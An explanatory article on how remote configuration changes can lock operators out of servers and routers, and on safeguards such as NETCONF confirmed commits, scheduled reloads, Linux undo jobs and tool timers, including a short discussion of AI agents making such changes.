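# Conventions for system changes that could cut off the operator's own access

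## How a remote change can lock out the person making it

Most servers, routers and firewalls are in unattended data centres and equipment rooms, so the people who run them, their operators, connect over a network. They usually do this through SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol that gives a user an encrypted command line on a distant machine. On the server, a login service, normally a program named sshd, waits for these connections on port 22 unless someone has changed the port.

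A self-affecting change is a change to a system that can break the connection or program through which the operator is making it. Examples include turning on a firewall and giving a new address to a network interface (the physical or virtual port that joins a machine to a network). If such a change goes wrong, it can cause a lockout, which means the operator can no longer log in to or command the system because of something they did.

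Unlike other mistakes, a lockout takes away the access the operator needs to fix it. An operator who takes down a website by misspelling a setting still has a command line, and can read the error log, correct the spelling and restart the site. If the operator makes an equally small mistake in the firewall and it begins to discard SSH traffic, the correction is still one line long, but the operator can't connect to the server to make it. The server may be running with all its data intact and stay out of reach until somebody finds another way in.

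An operator who logs in to a new server over SSH can easily be locked out by turning on its firewall to secure it. By default, the firewall refuses every incoming connection that no rule allows, and nobody has yet written a rule for SSH. The terminal freezes, and new attempts to connect fail. EPY Host's *How to Regain Access After a UFW/Firewalld SSH Lockout*, a hosting company's tutorial, calls this "a rite of passage for almost every system administrator", though this is only an impression. The tutorial adds that a firewall will often let an existing connection continue. This is arguably worse, because the operator sees a working terminal, logs out, and discovers the lockout at the next login.

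### The management path

The management path is everything that must work for an operator to reach and command a system: the client on the operator's computer, the network route, the firewall, the login service, the credentials and the permissions. A failure in any one of these parts stops the operator. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting SSH errors*, a guide for customers who cannot log in to their rented virtual machines (servers simulated in software on shared hardware), covers failures in all of them.

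The client records each server's host key, which identifies the server cryptographically, and checks it at every connection. Reinstalling a server normally gives it a new host key, so the client reports a mismatch. This is the mildest kind of lockout because the operator can fix it by deleting the old record from a computer they still control.

A machine's routes determine where it sends packets, and a connection needs working routes in both directions. Moore (2015), an engineer at Google, traced one failure to a default route that someone had deleted by accident. The default route covers every destination outside the local network, so without it replies could not reach outside users, even though the login service, SSH, had started normally. One command re-created the route, and SSH worked again. Moore could issue that command because it went to Google's own control interface without passing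 through the customer's network. If restoring the route had required logging in to the server, the missing route would have prevented the repair.

Deleting the firewall rule that admits port 22 blocks SSH connections to that port. A correct rule in the wrong place in the list can have the same effect. Operators sometimes move sshd, the login service, from port 22 to another port, such as 2222, to avoid automated attacks. If the firewall still admits only port 22, nobody can connect, even though each setting is valid by itself. EPY Host points out that on UFW, a common Linux firewall, the command to "allow ssh" opens port 22, whatever port sshd is using.

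Credentials are the keys or passwords that prove who the operator is. Google's OS Login feature ties logins to Google accounts. When an administrator turns it on, the affected machines stop accepting SSH keys from the older store, possibly including the administrator's own. According to Google Cloud's guide, an operator can also lose access without deliberately changing any credentials. If an operator who has added keys to a machine by hand logs in once through Google's web console, the console creates a temporary key. When that key expires, Google's software deletes the whole file of accepted keys, including the ones added by hand.

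Changing permissions can also lock an operator out. Under OS Login, a user with a valid key still needs the right role in Google's access system, so removing that role cuts off their access. An operator might also make a home directory writable by colleagues to share files, which can cause sshd to reject a key that worked before the change. On these machines, a full disk will also block login, because Google's software has to write a key to the disk each time a user logs in.

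### A worked example

Suppose an operator wants to move a server from 192.0.2.10 to 203.0.113.10, an address on a different network. The move requires setting the new address and a new gateway, the neighbouring router to which the server sends its outgoing traffic. The operator is logged in over SSH and enters the commands one at a time.

1. The operator types the command for the new address. The laptop sends it to 192.0.2.10, where the server receives it and carries it out.
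2. The server no longer answers to 192.0.2.10. The SSH connection belongs to a fixed pair of addresses, one at each end, so it cannot carry on from the new one.
3. The operator types the command for the new gateway. The laptop sends this to 192.0.2.10 as well, and nothing there replies. The laptop tries again for a while, and the terminal appears to hang.
4. The operator opens a fresh connection to 203.0.113.10. The packets may well arrive, but the server has no usable gateway on its new network and cannot send its replies back.

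The second command would have made the server reachable, but it never arrived because the first one ended the connection. Both commands were correct, and the mistake was sending them separately over that connection.

The GitHub user prasad-dash reported a less severe case in *SSH Freezes on remote IP Change using netsh*. The user changed a virtual machine's address from 11.1.1.90 to 11.1.1.6 with a single command over SSH, and the session froze. The reply was that the disconnect "makes sense and is by design". Both addresses were on the same local network, so a new connection to 11.1.1.6 had a fair chance of working. But a frozen terminal looks the same whether the change has succeeded or failed, so the operator has to try the new address to find out.

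### Running, startup and candidate configurations

How long a lockout lasts depends partly on where the device has stored the bad setting. Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues (2011) define the standard terms in *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)*, which specifies a protocol for configuring network devices by program. The running configuration holds the settings a device is using now. The startup configuration holds those it loads when it boots. The candidate configuration is a draft that an operator can edit and check without affecting the device. Committing the draft puts it into use. Every device has a running configuration. The other two are optional, as Bjorklund, Schoenwaelder and colleagues (2018) note in *Network Management Datastore Architecture (NMDA)*, a revision of the model. In standard NETCONF, an operator can change the startup configuration only by copying the running one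 into it.

On a device that keeps its running configuration separate from its startup configuration, a new setting is temporary until someone saves it. Microchip's *Avoiding Unit Network Management Connection Loss* explains that if a bad setting cuts the connection, switching the unit off and on again restores the last saved configuration. An operator who saves a setting before checking it loses this protection. Someone also has to reach the power switch, which is not easy when the equipment is mounted outdoors, so Microchip added an automatic restart.

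On Linux servers, a lockout can come well after the change that caused it. Linux System Roles, a collection of ready-made scripts for the automation program Ansible, includes one that sets up networking. With one of the two systems it supports, the script only writes files, and the changes don't take effect until the network interface restarts. A mistake in those files can therefore lock the operator out at the next reboot, when they may have forgotten the edit.

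A candidate configuration would have prevented the lockout in the worked example. The operator puts both settings in the draft, and the device applies them together. The old connection still drops, but the server can answer at its new address. This would not have helped if the operator had typed the wrong address, because a device can check that a draft is valid but not that it matches what the operator intended. The usual remedy for that mistake is automatic rollback, in which the device restores the old settings unless the operator confirms the new ones.

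### In-band and out-of-band access

In-band access uses the same network or services that the managed system provides or depends on. Out-of-band access uses a separate path, such as a serial console, which is meant to work when the main network does not. *OPSEC Practices* (Kaeo, 2007), a survey of how internet providers protect their equipment, distinguishes the two by whether the control traffic takes the same path as the data crossing the network. Most of the providers preferred out-of-band management, chiefly for security.

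The other reason for out-of-band access is reachability. *Out Of Band Access*, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, reproduces the clause of RFC 1812, a requirements document for internet routers, that makes such access compulsory so that a network's control centre can still reach a router when the network is down. *Out of band best practices* (2025), from the network equipment maker Cisco, lists lockouts caused by maintenance work that accidentally cuts the connection among the uses for out-of-band access.

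*Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes options for the second path that range from a dedicated physical network, the most secure and most expensive, to a virtual network that shares its cables with ordinary traffic. The guidance focuses on intruders, but separation also matters for lockouts. If both paths use the same cable and interface, an operator who disables that interface loses both. To know whether a path labeled "out-of-band" will survive a particular change, the operator has to trace what it runs through.

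### When the operator is a program

Software that manages a system remotely can be locked out too. Enns and colleagues expected the client in NETCONF to be a script or application, and much routine administration is now automated in this way. Laravel Forge, for example, is a commercial service that manages customers' web servers over SSH. A customer can delete the firewall rule for port 22, either in Forge's interface or on the server. According to Laravel's *Deleted SSH firewall rule*, Forge then cannot connect to restore the rule. Like the operator whose terminal froze, Forge has the right credentials and only a simple fix to make, but it cannot reach the server. The customer has to get in through the hosting provider, for instance by using the console in the provider's web dashboard, and add the port by hand.

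Ansible has the same difficulty, since it usually works over SSH and some of its scripts reconfigure the network that carries SSH. The networking script from Linux System Roles rejects invalid settings, but its maintainers warn that there is "no protection against wrong (but valid) configuration" and that recovery may require physical access to the machine. They advise users to plan a careful sequence of steps, so the safety of the change depends on whoever writes them. Dedicated management products carry the same risk. Cisco's *Change Manager Access Interface Settings* warns that editing the interface through which a central manager controls a firewall can disrupt their connection, whether the edit is made on the firewall or the manager.

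Forge and Ansible carry out steps that a programmer or operator chose beforehand. An agent, as the term is used here, is a language model that issues commands, reads the results and chooses its next step. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how, without an agent, the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one. An administrator working this way has a chance to notice that a step will cut the connection. Using an agent removes that chance unless something else in the system provides it.

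The agent tooling is the software between the model and the system, which defines the commands the model can issue and the checks they pass through. Much of it now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an interface standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the number at the start of the year. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a language model through this protocol. The tools are functions, and Model Context Protocol's *server concepts* describes a design in which the model decides when to call them. One MCP server might offer a tool that runs any command on a Linux machine. Another might offer only a tool that adds a firewall rule, and its programmer could make that tool refuse any rule that blocks SSH.

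An agent's management path can also be longer than a person's. If the agent program runs on the server it is changing but its model runs in a remote data centre, the path includes the server's outgoing traffic. A firewall rule that blocks outgoing connections would cut the program off from its model mid-task, even if port 22 stayed open.

Operators have worked out conventions for safely making changes that could cut off their own access. One view is that AI agents will learn these conventions from text. Language models train on the manuals, tutorials and forum threads that describe them, so a capable model should take the precautions a careful administrator would. Another view is that the conventions have to be built into the tools, so that the precaution happens whether or not the model thinks of it. There is a precedent in conventional software. Junos Space makes its changes with automatic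 rollback by default on every device that supports it, according to Juniper Networks' *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform*.

The remaining view is that only people, not agents, should have permission to change the management path. This also has a precedent in Kaeo's survey, where providers gave most staff only a minimal set of commands and had scripts log in under a dedicated account whose rights determined which commands the scripts could run. A strict rule of this kind would prevent agents from locking anyone out with these commands, but it would also prevent them from doing much of a network administrator's job.

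## Confirmed commits that roll back unless confirmed

A confirmed commit is a change that the device reverses automatically unless a second command confirms it within a set time. If the change locks the operator out, they cannot send the second command, so the device restores the old settings and the operator can log in again. The word "confirmed" here means "to be confirmed", although it suggests that somebody has already confirmed the commit. Hansford (2013) explained this in *RFC Errata*, a public list of proposed corrections to internet standards, and attributed the usage to Junos, the operating system of Juniper Networks' routers and switches.

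### The rules in the NETCONF standard

NETCONF includes the confirmed commit as an optional feature for devices that have a candidate configuration. Enns and colleagues define the procedure as follows:

1. The client edits the candidate configuration and sends a commit marked "confirmed".
2. The device puts the candidate configuration into use as its running configuration and starts a timer. The timer lasts 600 seconds unless the client sets another value.
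3. The client tests the change.
4. If the tests succeed, the client sends an ordinary commit without the mark (the confirming commit), and the device keeps the change.
5. If the timer runs out first, the device restores its earlier running configuration.

On a device with a separate startup configuration, the client must also copy the running configuration into it after step 4 so that the change persists after a reboot.

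A client that needs more time can send another commit marked "confirmed" before the timer runs out. The new commit restarts the timer and can include further changes, so an operator can make a large change in stages. Hansford's correction adds that if nobody confirms the last stage, the device returns to its state before the first one. On Junos, a client can postpone the rollback indefinitely by repeating these commits, or set a single timer of up to 4,294,967,295 seconds (about 136 years), according to Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*. A very long timer gives no real protection, because a lockout can last until the timer runs out.

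A client that finds a problem while it is still connected can send a cancel command, and the device immediately restores the old settings. The device also restores them if it reboots or the client's session ends before the timer runs out. The session rule can shorten a lockout, but only once the device detects that the session has ended. If a new firewall rule discards the client's packets, the device receives nothing from the client, just as when an operator pauses to read the screen. If the device doesn't detect that the session has ended, it restores the old settings when the timer runs out.

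### The 2005 argument over dropped sessions and reboots

The feature went from Junos into the first NETCONF standard, RFC 4741, in December 2006. The rules for lost sessions and reboots came out of an argument the year before between Rob Enns of Juniper Networks and Andy Bierman, who both later edited the current standard. In the draft they were discussing, the timer kept running after the client had lost its session. Bierman (2005), in *More confirmed-commit issues*, described what could happen if two managers (people or programs) were configuring the same device:

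1. Manager A sends a confirmed commit and then loses its connection.
2. Manager B, unaware of the timer, locks the device and starts editing a draft based on A's new settings.
3. Manager A reconnects but cannot get the lock.
4. A's timer runs out. The device restores the settings from before A's change while B is still working, so B's draft rests on settings that are no longer there.

Bierman called the design "fragile". Enns thought that operators would like a rule this simple, and that no standard could make up for network managers not knowing what the others are doing.

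They also disagreed about reboots. Enns suggested that an intentional reboot during the waiting period should count as confirmation. Bierman objected that an attacker without an account could then make a change permanent by forcing a reboot at the right moment. A change that crashed the device would also become permanent, and the device might reboot forever. Bierman dropped the objection once the group agreed that either a lost session or a reboot would cause a rollback. After that, a dropped connection could no longer do damage by itself, though misuse still could.

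Enns and colleagues strongly advise clients to lock the configuration before they start editing. The rollback restores the whole earlier configuration, so without a lock it can also remove changes another manager has made in the meantime. However, Bierman pointed out that NETCONF locks are supposed to be short, while a lock that protects a confirmed commit may have to last ten minutes or more.

### The persist token and the dispute about reboots

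Rolling back when the session ends can undo some correct changes. When the operator in the earlier example moves a server from 192.0.2.10 to 203.0.113.10, the old connection drops even if both the address and the gateway are right. A device following the basic NETCONF rules would then undo the change, even though it had worked.

The 2011 revision of the standard added the persist token, which solves this problem. The client includes a string, preferably a random one, in the confirmed commit. The device then keeps the timer running after the session ends, and any session that presents the same string can confirm or cancel the change. In the example, the client would lose its connection, log in at the new address and confirm from there. It would also have to take a new lock, because the device releases a session's lock when that session ends.

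The revision did not settle whether a persistent confirmed commit also survives a reboot. One passage requires the device to restore the old settings after a reboot "for any reason". Another allows only a timeout or a cancellation to end a persistent confirmed commit. Hansford raised the conflict on the NETCONF mailing list in May 2019, in a thread titled *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*. Watsen (2019), one of the working group's chairs, replied that only the timer and the cancel command should end the commit. The chairs then proposed exempting persistent confirmed commits from the reboot rule.

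Bierman (2019) replied that nothing in the standard pointed to such an intention, and that a correction should not make existing products non-compliant. Another objection was that if a client sets a long timer and then disappears, nobody else has the token needed to cancel the change, so rebooting the device is the only way to avoid the wait. On the other side, Watsen argued that some small devices may need to reboot to apply any new settings. If every reboot undoes the change, these devices can never complete a confirmed commit, and a bad change could leave them unusable.

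The compromise was to make it optional for a device to continue a persistent confirmed commit after a reboot. Bierman accepted this in June, and Jethanandani (2019) submitted it as a correction in *RFC Errata*. The standards body verified the correction that August. The corrected text says that the device "MAY continue" the commit, so two devices can both follow the standard and behave differently. An operator whose change involves a reboot has to check the manufacturer's documentation or test the behavior on a spare device.

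### A good change and a bad change on Junos

Operators who type commands on a Junos device get the same protection from `commit confirmed`. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Configuration* says they have ten minutes to confirm by default and can change that limit. The device prints a warning that it will roll the change back, and `show system commit` displays the minutes remaining. The operator confirms with `commit` or with `commit check`, which otherwise only tests the draft for errors.

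Suppose an operator wants a router to accept SSH connections only from their office, where all addresses begin with 198.51.100. The operator logs in over SSH, writes a filter and allows five minutes for testing. In one case the operator types the office's addresses correctly, and in the other types 198.51.10 by mistake.

| Time | Correct addresses | Mistyped addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The operator enters `commit confirmed 5`. The router finds no errors, applies the filter and starts the timer. | The same happens, because the mistyped addresses are valid. |
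| 14:01 | The operator opens a second SSH connection from the office and logs in. | The terminal freezes, and a second SSH connection gets no reply. |
| 14:02 | The operator enters `commit`, and the router cancels the rollback. | The operator has no way to send a command. |
| 14:05 | The filter stays in place. | The router restores the old configuration. |
| 14:06 | The operator logs out. | The operator logs in again and corrects the filter. |

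The lockout lasted about five minutes and ended without anyone's help. After a plain `commit`, it would have lasted until somebody reached the router another way.

### What operators report

A February 2022 thread on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group, gives some idea of how engineers use the feature. It began when lyndon (2022) asked how to back out after typing `delete interfaces` on a Juniper switch. Until it is committed, the command only changes a draft, which the operator can discard. But another participant's coworker typed the same command and committed it, and a second coworker had to roll the change back through an out-of-band console.

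Several replies mentioned the trips that a bad commit can cause. Mike (2022) recalled typing mistakes that meant sending someone to a site hours away, and wrote that `commit confirmed` had ended these trips. Shaw (2022), in *junos config commit question*, thought the common habit of typing `commit and-quit`, which commits the change and leaves the editor in one step, was bound to end in a drive to the data centre. Shaw suspected that slow commits on some devices encourage the habit.

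In *junos config commit question*, DeLong (2022) suggested undoing a mistake by loading the previous configuration with `rollback 1` and committing it. Another engineer, Jay Hennigan, objected that a remote operator can't do this if the first commit has broken the connection. DeLong answered that such an operator should have used `commit confirmed`.

The feature can also undo a working change if the operator forgets to confirm it. One engineer kept an egg timer next to the keyboard as a reminder. The terminal beeped only after the rollback. DeLong replied that the work was easy to recover. Junos records the confirmed commit and the rollback as two full commits, so `rollback 1` restores the lost change. Even so, the network has gone through an unplanned change.

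These accounts come from a few engineers who mostly like the feature, so they don't show how often it prevents a lockout. They do suggest that forgetting to confirm does much less harm than a lockout. An engineer who forgets has to run a few commands and may cause a short disruption, while a lockout on a distant router can take a day to fix.

### What a confirmation proves

A device cancels the rollback when it receives a valid confirmation, regardless of what the operator tested. How much the confirmation proves about the operator's access depends on the connection that carried it.

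A confirmation sent over the old session is the weakest evidence that access still works, because a firewall may keep that session open while it refuses new ones. An operator who confirms because the terminal still responds has shown only that this session survived, and has turned off the rollback. The engineer with the egg timer tested changes by waiting a few minutes and pressing Enter a few times, which would catch a broken route but miss a rule that blocks only new connections.

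A fresh login tests much more of the management path than an open session does, including the route and the operator's permissions. A careful operator keeps the old session open, logs in again, and confirms the commit only if the new login works. If it fails while the old session still responds, the operator can repair the change immediately.

In NETCONF's basic confirmed commit, the confirmation must come from the session that made the change, so it doesn't show that a new login would work. The client has to test that separately, and the protocol doesn't require it to. With a persist token, the client can close its session, reconnect and confirm from the new session, so that the confirmation cannot arrive unless a new login has succeeded. This seems worth doing even when nobody expects the change to break the connection.

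Enns and colleagues leave the choice of test to the client, since the right test depends on the change. They suggest, for example, pinging, comparing the device's routing table before and after, and looking for signs of the particular change, such as a newly added neighbour. A successful ping shows that packets travel both ways, but it could succeed even if the login service were down.

A fresh login tests access from only one place and with one account, so it won't show whether the new filter blocks a colleague on call at home. It also won't show whether the device will still be reachable after a reboot.

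The command that confirms a change can also apply new ones. Up to 32 people can edit the configuration of a Junos device at the same time, and by default they share one draft. When any of them enters `commit`, the device applies everyone's edits. An operator who confirms a tested change with `commit` may therefore also apply a colleague's half-finished edit, with no timer to roll it back. The NETCONF standard also allows extra changes in a confirming commit. Nokia's router operating system, SR OS, forbids them, which seems safer.

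### Letting software confirm the change

Some manufacturers have replaced the person's test with a health check, an automatic test that runs after a change and determines whether the change is kept. Junos Space, the management program that uses confirmed commits by default, does this. According to Juniper Networks, the program sends the change and then calls a routine that verifies the new configuration on the device. If the routine returns "true", Junos Space confirms the commit. If it returns "false", the configuration rolls back. If it returns nothing within ten minutes, Junos Space reports a failure, and the device's own timer restores the old settings. If a device loses its connection and rolls back before reconnecting, an operator has to log in and check which configuration it has.

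Customers with many Palo Alto Networks firewalls usually manage them from a central server called Panorama. Since version 9.1 of the firewall software, each firewall can test its own connection to Panorama after every change, according to the company's *Automatic Panorama Connection Recovery*. The administrator sets the number of attempts and the interval between them. If every attempt fails, the firewall returns to its last running configuration. When two firewalls work as a pair, each runs its own test, and they synchronise their settings only after both tests succeed.

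The firewall also tests the connection every hour, in case a change elsewhere in the network has broken it. Palo Alto Networks' descriptions differ on what happens if this test fails. The longer one mentions an entry in the system log, while the shorter one says the test triggers a rollback.

This check runs automatically at any hour, so no one has to remember to confirm the commit. But it tests whether the firewall can reach Panorama, not whether an operator can log in to the firewall, so a rule that blocks every administrator's SSH connection would pass. An administrator could still send a correction through Panorama. The check can also fail for reasons unrelated to the change, and a fault on Panorama's side during the test could undo good settings. Palo Alto Networks' *Enable Automated Commit Recovery* warns that the feature may reverse the first configuration sent to a newly installed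 firewall that sets itself up automatically, and recommends five attempts for these firewalls. It also tells administrators to switch the feature on separately from any other change, since the firewall cannot roll back if the change that switches it on also breaks the connection.

Customers had asked for something simpler. Tom (2018), who knew `commit confirmed` from Juniper equipment, asked on Palo Alto's forum how to get the same protection on the company's remote firewalls and learned that someone had already requested it. Someone replied in 2022 that the Panorama check doesn't help customers without Panorama. If they lock themselves out and have no out-of-band access, they still have to travel to the site or find someone there.

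### Support in other systems

Cisco's router software IOS XR also has a `commit confirmed` command. Kommu announced a commit timer for Arista's switches in February 2017. An Arista operator prepares changes in a named draft called a configuration session and must commit the session a second time before the timer runs out.

VyOS, a router operating system based on Linux, has a more disruptive version. According to *Command Line Interface*, part of an older VyOS manual, the router reboots into its previous configuration if the operator doesn't confirm in time. The reboot interrupts all traffic through the router, including traffic the change didn't affect. The developers have since added an option to restore the settings without rebooting, but left the reboot as the default. In *How do I cancel a commit-confirm if the commit fails?*, a user describes another problem. The user set a one-minute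 limit, and the commit failed because of an error in the firewall settings. The list of scheduled reboots was empty, so the user kept working, but the router rebooted a minute later because the timer had started before the commit failed.

Details vary even between systems that follow the standard fairly closely. IP Infusion's network operating system, OcNOS, rolls back after 300 seconds by default and lets another session confirm the commit by giving its ID. RESTCONF, a web-based relative of NETCONF, has no official confirmed commit, so YumaWorks' *How to use the confirmed commit procedure in RESTCONF* describes a private extension. OpenConfig's *gnmi ext.proto* defines an optional confirmed commit extension for gNMI, another management protocol. Operators who move between systems can't assume that the same term means the same protection. Some systems have no such feature, so their operators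 have to build the timer themselves.

### What a rollback cannot restore

A rollback restores settings, but it cannot recover traffic dropped while the bad settings were in use or reopen connections that broke. With the default timer, a mistake that stops customer traffic as well as management traffic can cause a ten-minute outage. A shorter timer reduces the damage but leaves less time for testing.

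A rollback may not restore everything an operator needs, because NETCONF does not treat user files and databases as configuration. Enns and colleagues let each manufacturer decide whether a database of user logins on the device counts as configuration. If a change deletes the operator's account from such a database, the rollback might restore every firewall rule and still leave the operator unable to log in.

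Changes that span several devices are harder. For example, a private link between two offices may need matching settings on the router at each end. The operator can send a confirmed commit to both routers and confirm only after the link works, so both roll back if either end fails. But the two timers run separately. If the operator confirms the first router and then loses contact with the second, only the second rolls back, and their settings no longer match. Enns and colleagues consider a complete guarantee across devices too demanding, and recommend locking, testing and confirming all of them in parallel to keep the risky period short.

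Colleagues' work also remains at risk. Locking the configuration protects it but makes everyone else wait. The draft standard *NETCONF and RESTCONF Private Candidate Datastores* (Cumming and Wills, 2026) proposes giving each client its own copy of the candidate configuration, so that nobody commits another client's edits by accident. The device would report a conflict when two clients had changed the same setting. Separate copies need such a check. On Arista's switches, for example, each configuration session starts from a copy of the running configuration, and Arista's *Configure Session* warns that committing a session overwrites any changes others have made since it began.

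## Scheduled reloads and delayed undo jobs

On systems without confirmed commit, operators can, before making the change, set a timer to restore the old settings and cancel it once they know they can still log in. On many routers, the simplest way to restore the old settings is to reboot.

### Scheduling a reboot on Cisco IOS

Cisco IOS, the operating system of many of the company's routers and switches, normally applies each command as soon as the operator enters it. It keeps separate running and startup configurations, so a reboot discards unsaved changes. `reload in 5` schedules a reboot in five minutes. The delay can be as long as about 24 days, according to the *reload* entry in a Cisco command reference. `show reload` displays the scheduled reboot, and `reload cancel` stops it.

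Troy Rader of the University of Oklahoma set out the routine in a tip that Williams, a Cisco employee, posted on the company's forum:

1. Save the working configuration.
2. Enter `reload in 5`, or allow more time if the work needs it.
3. Make the change without saving it.
4. Test the change.
5. If it works, enter `reload cancel`.

A sixth step is to save the new configuration. An operator who forgets to do this will lose the change at the next reboot, which might come months later after a power cut.

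If the change locks the operator out at step 3, the router reboots when the timer expires and loads the configuration saved in step 1. Step 1 is needed because the startup configuration may be out of date, in which case a reboot would also remove older unsaved changes. But step 1 saves the entire running configuration, including any untested edit by a colleague, so it helps to compare the two configurations before saving.

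### What saving too early does

Suppose the operator adds a filter that blocks their own address and, out of habit, saves the configuration before testing it. The router reboots on schedule and loads the same filter. The operator is still locked out, and the reboot has also disconnected everyone whose traffic crosses the router, so not scheduling it would have done less harm.

This mistake is easy to make on IOS. If the running configuration has unsaved changes, the `reload` command displays a prompt to save them. An operator who remembers to set the timer halfway through the work will see this prompt and should answer "no", because "yes" copies the untested changes into the startup configuration.

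*Schedule reload before configuring the router* (2011), a post on the networking blog ipSpace, presents a script that automates the precaution. The script runs whenever someone enters `configure`, offers to schedule a reboot in 15 minutes, and answers "no" to the prompt about saving. The post warns against testing such scripts on a router in service because a faulty one can block the `configure` command. Only a reboot will then restore the command, provided that nobody has saved the script.

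### Restoring settings without a reboot

In older versions of IOS, rebooting the router was the only dependable way to remove a bad line. NetCraftsmen's *Configuration Rollback* explains that loading a saved file into a running router merges it with the current settings. The merge adds missing lines but leaves extra ones in place, so a new rule that blocks the operator could remain.

Cisco's *Configuration Replace and Configuration Rollback* (2011) describes the `configure replace` command, which compares a saved file with the running configuration, then adds and removes only the lines that differ. The revert timer, added in releases such as 12.4(20)T, combines this comparison with a deadline. The operator first sets up a place to store backups, then enters configuration mode with `configure terminal revert timer 5`. The router backs up its running configuration and restores it after five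 minutes unless the operator enters `configure confirm`. The operator can also trigger the restore immediately with `configure revert now`, or set it to run after a period of inactivity.

Commands still take effect one at a time, so the timer does not help an operator who needs two settings to change together. Confirming also leaves the startup configuration unchanged, so the operator has to save separately.

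*Reload in.. how about terminal revert?*, a network engineer's blog post, includes a log of a restore that took at most 27 seconds. The operator set a five-minute timer at 20:15:02. The device printed a warning at 20:19:03, began restoring at 20:20:03 and had finished by 20:20:30. A reboot usually takes minutes, because the router has to unpack and start its operating system. O'Reilly's reference to IOS commands describes a "warm" reload that saves time by keeping the software image in memory. But even a quick reboot interrupts every service on the router, while a restore may affect only the one the operator was changing.

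The advantage of a reboot is that it starts from a known file with nothing left over. According to Cisco's guide, the router can't remove a few commands without rebooting, and replacing the configuration without a reboot requires enough free memory to hold both configurations. The guide defines the time limit for `configure replace` in minutes, but one example describes a value of 120 as seconds. An operator who copies that example expecting a two-minute limit may be locked out for two hours.

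Cisco has since added stronger checks to the newer IOS XE. A feature described in slides from the company's 2025 Cisco Live conference validates a whole set of changes before applying them and returns to the last good configuration if something goes wrong. Operators would still need a timer to undo a valid filter that contains the wrong address.

### An undo job on a Linux server

On most Linux servers, programs read their settings from files when they start. If an operator saves a mistake in the SSH settings, a scheduled reboot would only load that mistake. The operator instead has to schedule a command that restores the old file.

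The usual tool is `at`, which runs a command once at a time the operator must specify, unless someone removes the job first. A background program called atd runs the job, even if the operator's session has closed. A restore command left waiting in the operator's own terminal might stop when the connection drops.

In this example the operator, working as the administrator account, wants to restrict SSH logins to a single user, maria, but misspells the name.

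- 09:00. The operator copies `/etc/ssh/sshd_config` to `/etc/ssh/sshd_config.old`.
- 09:01. The operator schedules the undo job with `at now + 10 minutes`. The job copies the old file back over the new one and restarts sshd. `atq` lists it as job 1, due at 09:11.
- 09:03. The operator adds the line `AllowUsers mari` and saves the file.
- 09:04. The operator restarts sshd. The line is valid, so sshd starts normally, and the existing session stays open.
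- 09:05. The operator tries to log in from a second terminal, and the server refuses. The first session could still repair the file, but the operator's internet connection fails and the session ends.
- 09:07. The internet connection returns. The server now refuses every login, including the operator's.
- 09:11. atd runs the job, which restores the old file and restarts sshd.
- 09:12. The operator logs in and corrects the spelling.

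If the spelling had been right, the second login at 09:05 would have succeeded, and the operator would have removed the job with `atrm 1`. The restore interrupts almost nothing, since the website or database on the same server keeps running, whereas a reboot would have stopped both.

### Ready-made timers for Linux

Some Linux tools make the backup and set the timer themselves. *iptables-apply* (Krafft and GW, 2006), a script for the long-established Linux firewall iptables, saves the current rules, applies the new ones and displays the question, "Can you establish NEW connections to the machine?" It restores the old rules if the operator answers anything other than "y" or doesn't answer before the timer runs out. The wording prompts the operator to test a new login.

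The default limit is ten seconds, according to the manual by Krafft and GW. That is very little time to open a second terminal and log in, so most operators will want a longer limit. The script can also write the new rules to a file for later use, but only after the operator answers "y", which prevents the early save that undermines `reload in`.

Linux sends a program a hang-up signal when its terminal closes, and the script responds to that signal by deleting its temporary copy of the old rules. If an operator closes the window while the script is waiting for an answer, the server may detect the disconnection and send the signal before the time is up, leaving the script with nothing to restore.

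Netplan, which configures networking on Ubuntu, has a similar command, `netplan try`. It applies the new network settings and waits 120 seconds by default for the operator to accept them. Launchpad's *[FFE] 'netplan try' feature in netplan 0.35*, the request to include the command in Ubuntu, explains that the delay gives the network time to settle. Netplan's manual notes that networks using STP, a protocol that prevents loops between switches, may take over a minute to settle, so a ten-second limit could undo a correct change.

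The same manual mentions known bugs and tells users to check that the old settings came back after a timeout. It says a reboot should fix any problem, but that users should check the files on disk first. If the faulty settings are still there, the reboot will load them again.

firewalld, a firewall manager common on Red Hat's systems, puts the time limit on individual rules. As Arch Linux's *firewall-cmd* describes, an operator can add a rule with `--timeout=5m`, and firewalld removes it after five minutes. There is no default. There is also no way to confirm the rule, so an operator who wants to keep it has to add it again without the limit. If the rule blocks a range of addresses that turns out to include the operator's own, access comes back when the rule expires.

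The `--timeout` option in firewalld works only for additions, so an operator can't put a time limit on removing the rule that admits SSH. The operator can instead remove the rule from the runtime configuration and leave it in the permanent one. Running `firewall-cmd --reload` then restores the rule by replacing the runtime configuration with the permanent one. The operator can schedule that command with `at` before removing the rule.

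### Reverting when the session drops

MikroTik's routers offer Safe Mode, which has no fixed deadline. The router keeps a history of changes and undoes those made in Safe Mode if the operator's session ends abnormally. This suits a change that should not interrupt the connection. In *Safe Mode Powercycle*, a thread on the company's forum, the user Stril reports removing an address from an interface and finding the old configuration restored ten minutes later. Another user's devices recovered in a second or two. As with NETCONF's session rule, the wait depends on how soon the device detects the lost connection, and Stril's ten-minute wait occurred when connecting over a wide-area network.

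Stril then repeated the mistake and switched the router off and on, but the bad change was still there. MikroTik's RouterOS saves each change immediately, so restarting doesn't undo it. Users in the thread reported the same behavior in version 6.40.4 but disagreed about whether it was a bug. An operator used to running `reload in` on Cisco equipment would get no protection from a scheduled restart on such a router.

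Another participant managed remote routers through a VPN, an encrypted connection across the internet, and sometimes needed to move the VPN from a mobile link to local Wi-Fi. The move always closed the session, which triggered Safe Mode to undo the move even when the Wi-Fi worked. Turning Safe Mode off first meant a trip to the site if the Wi-Fi then failed. The user asked for a version of Safe Mode with a five-minute timer, which would have left time to log in again over the new link.

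### Requiring a new connection

On NixOS, a Linux distribution that keeps earlier versions of the whole system configuration, the software company Serokell's tool deploy-rs makes the test automatically. It follows these steps:

1. The tool activates the new configuration on the server.
2. The server creates a small file and waits for someone to delete it.
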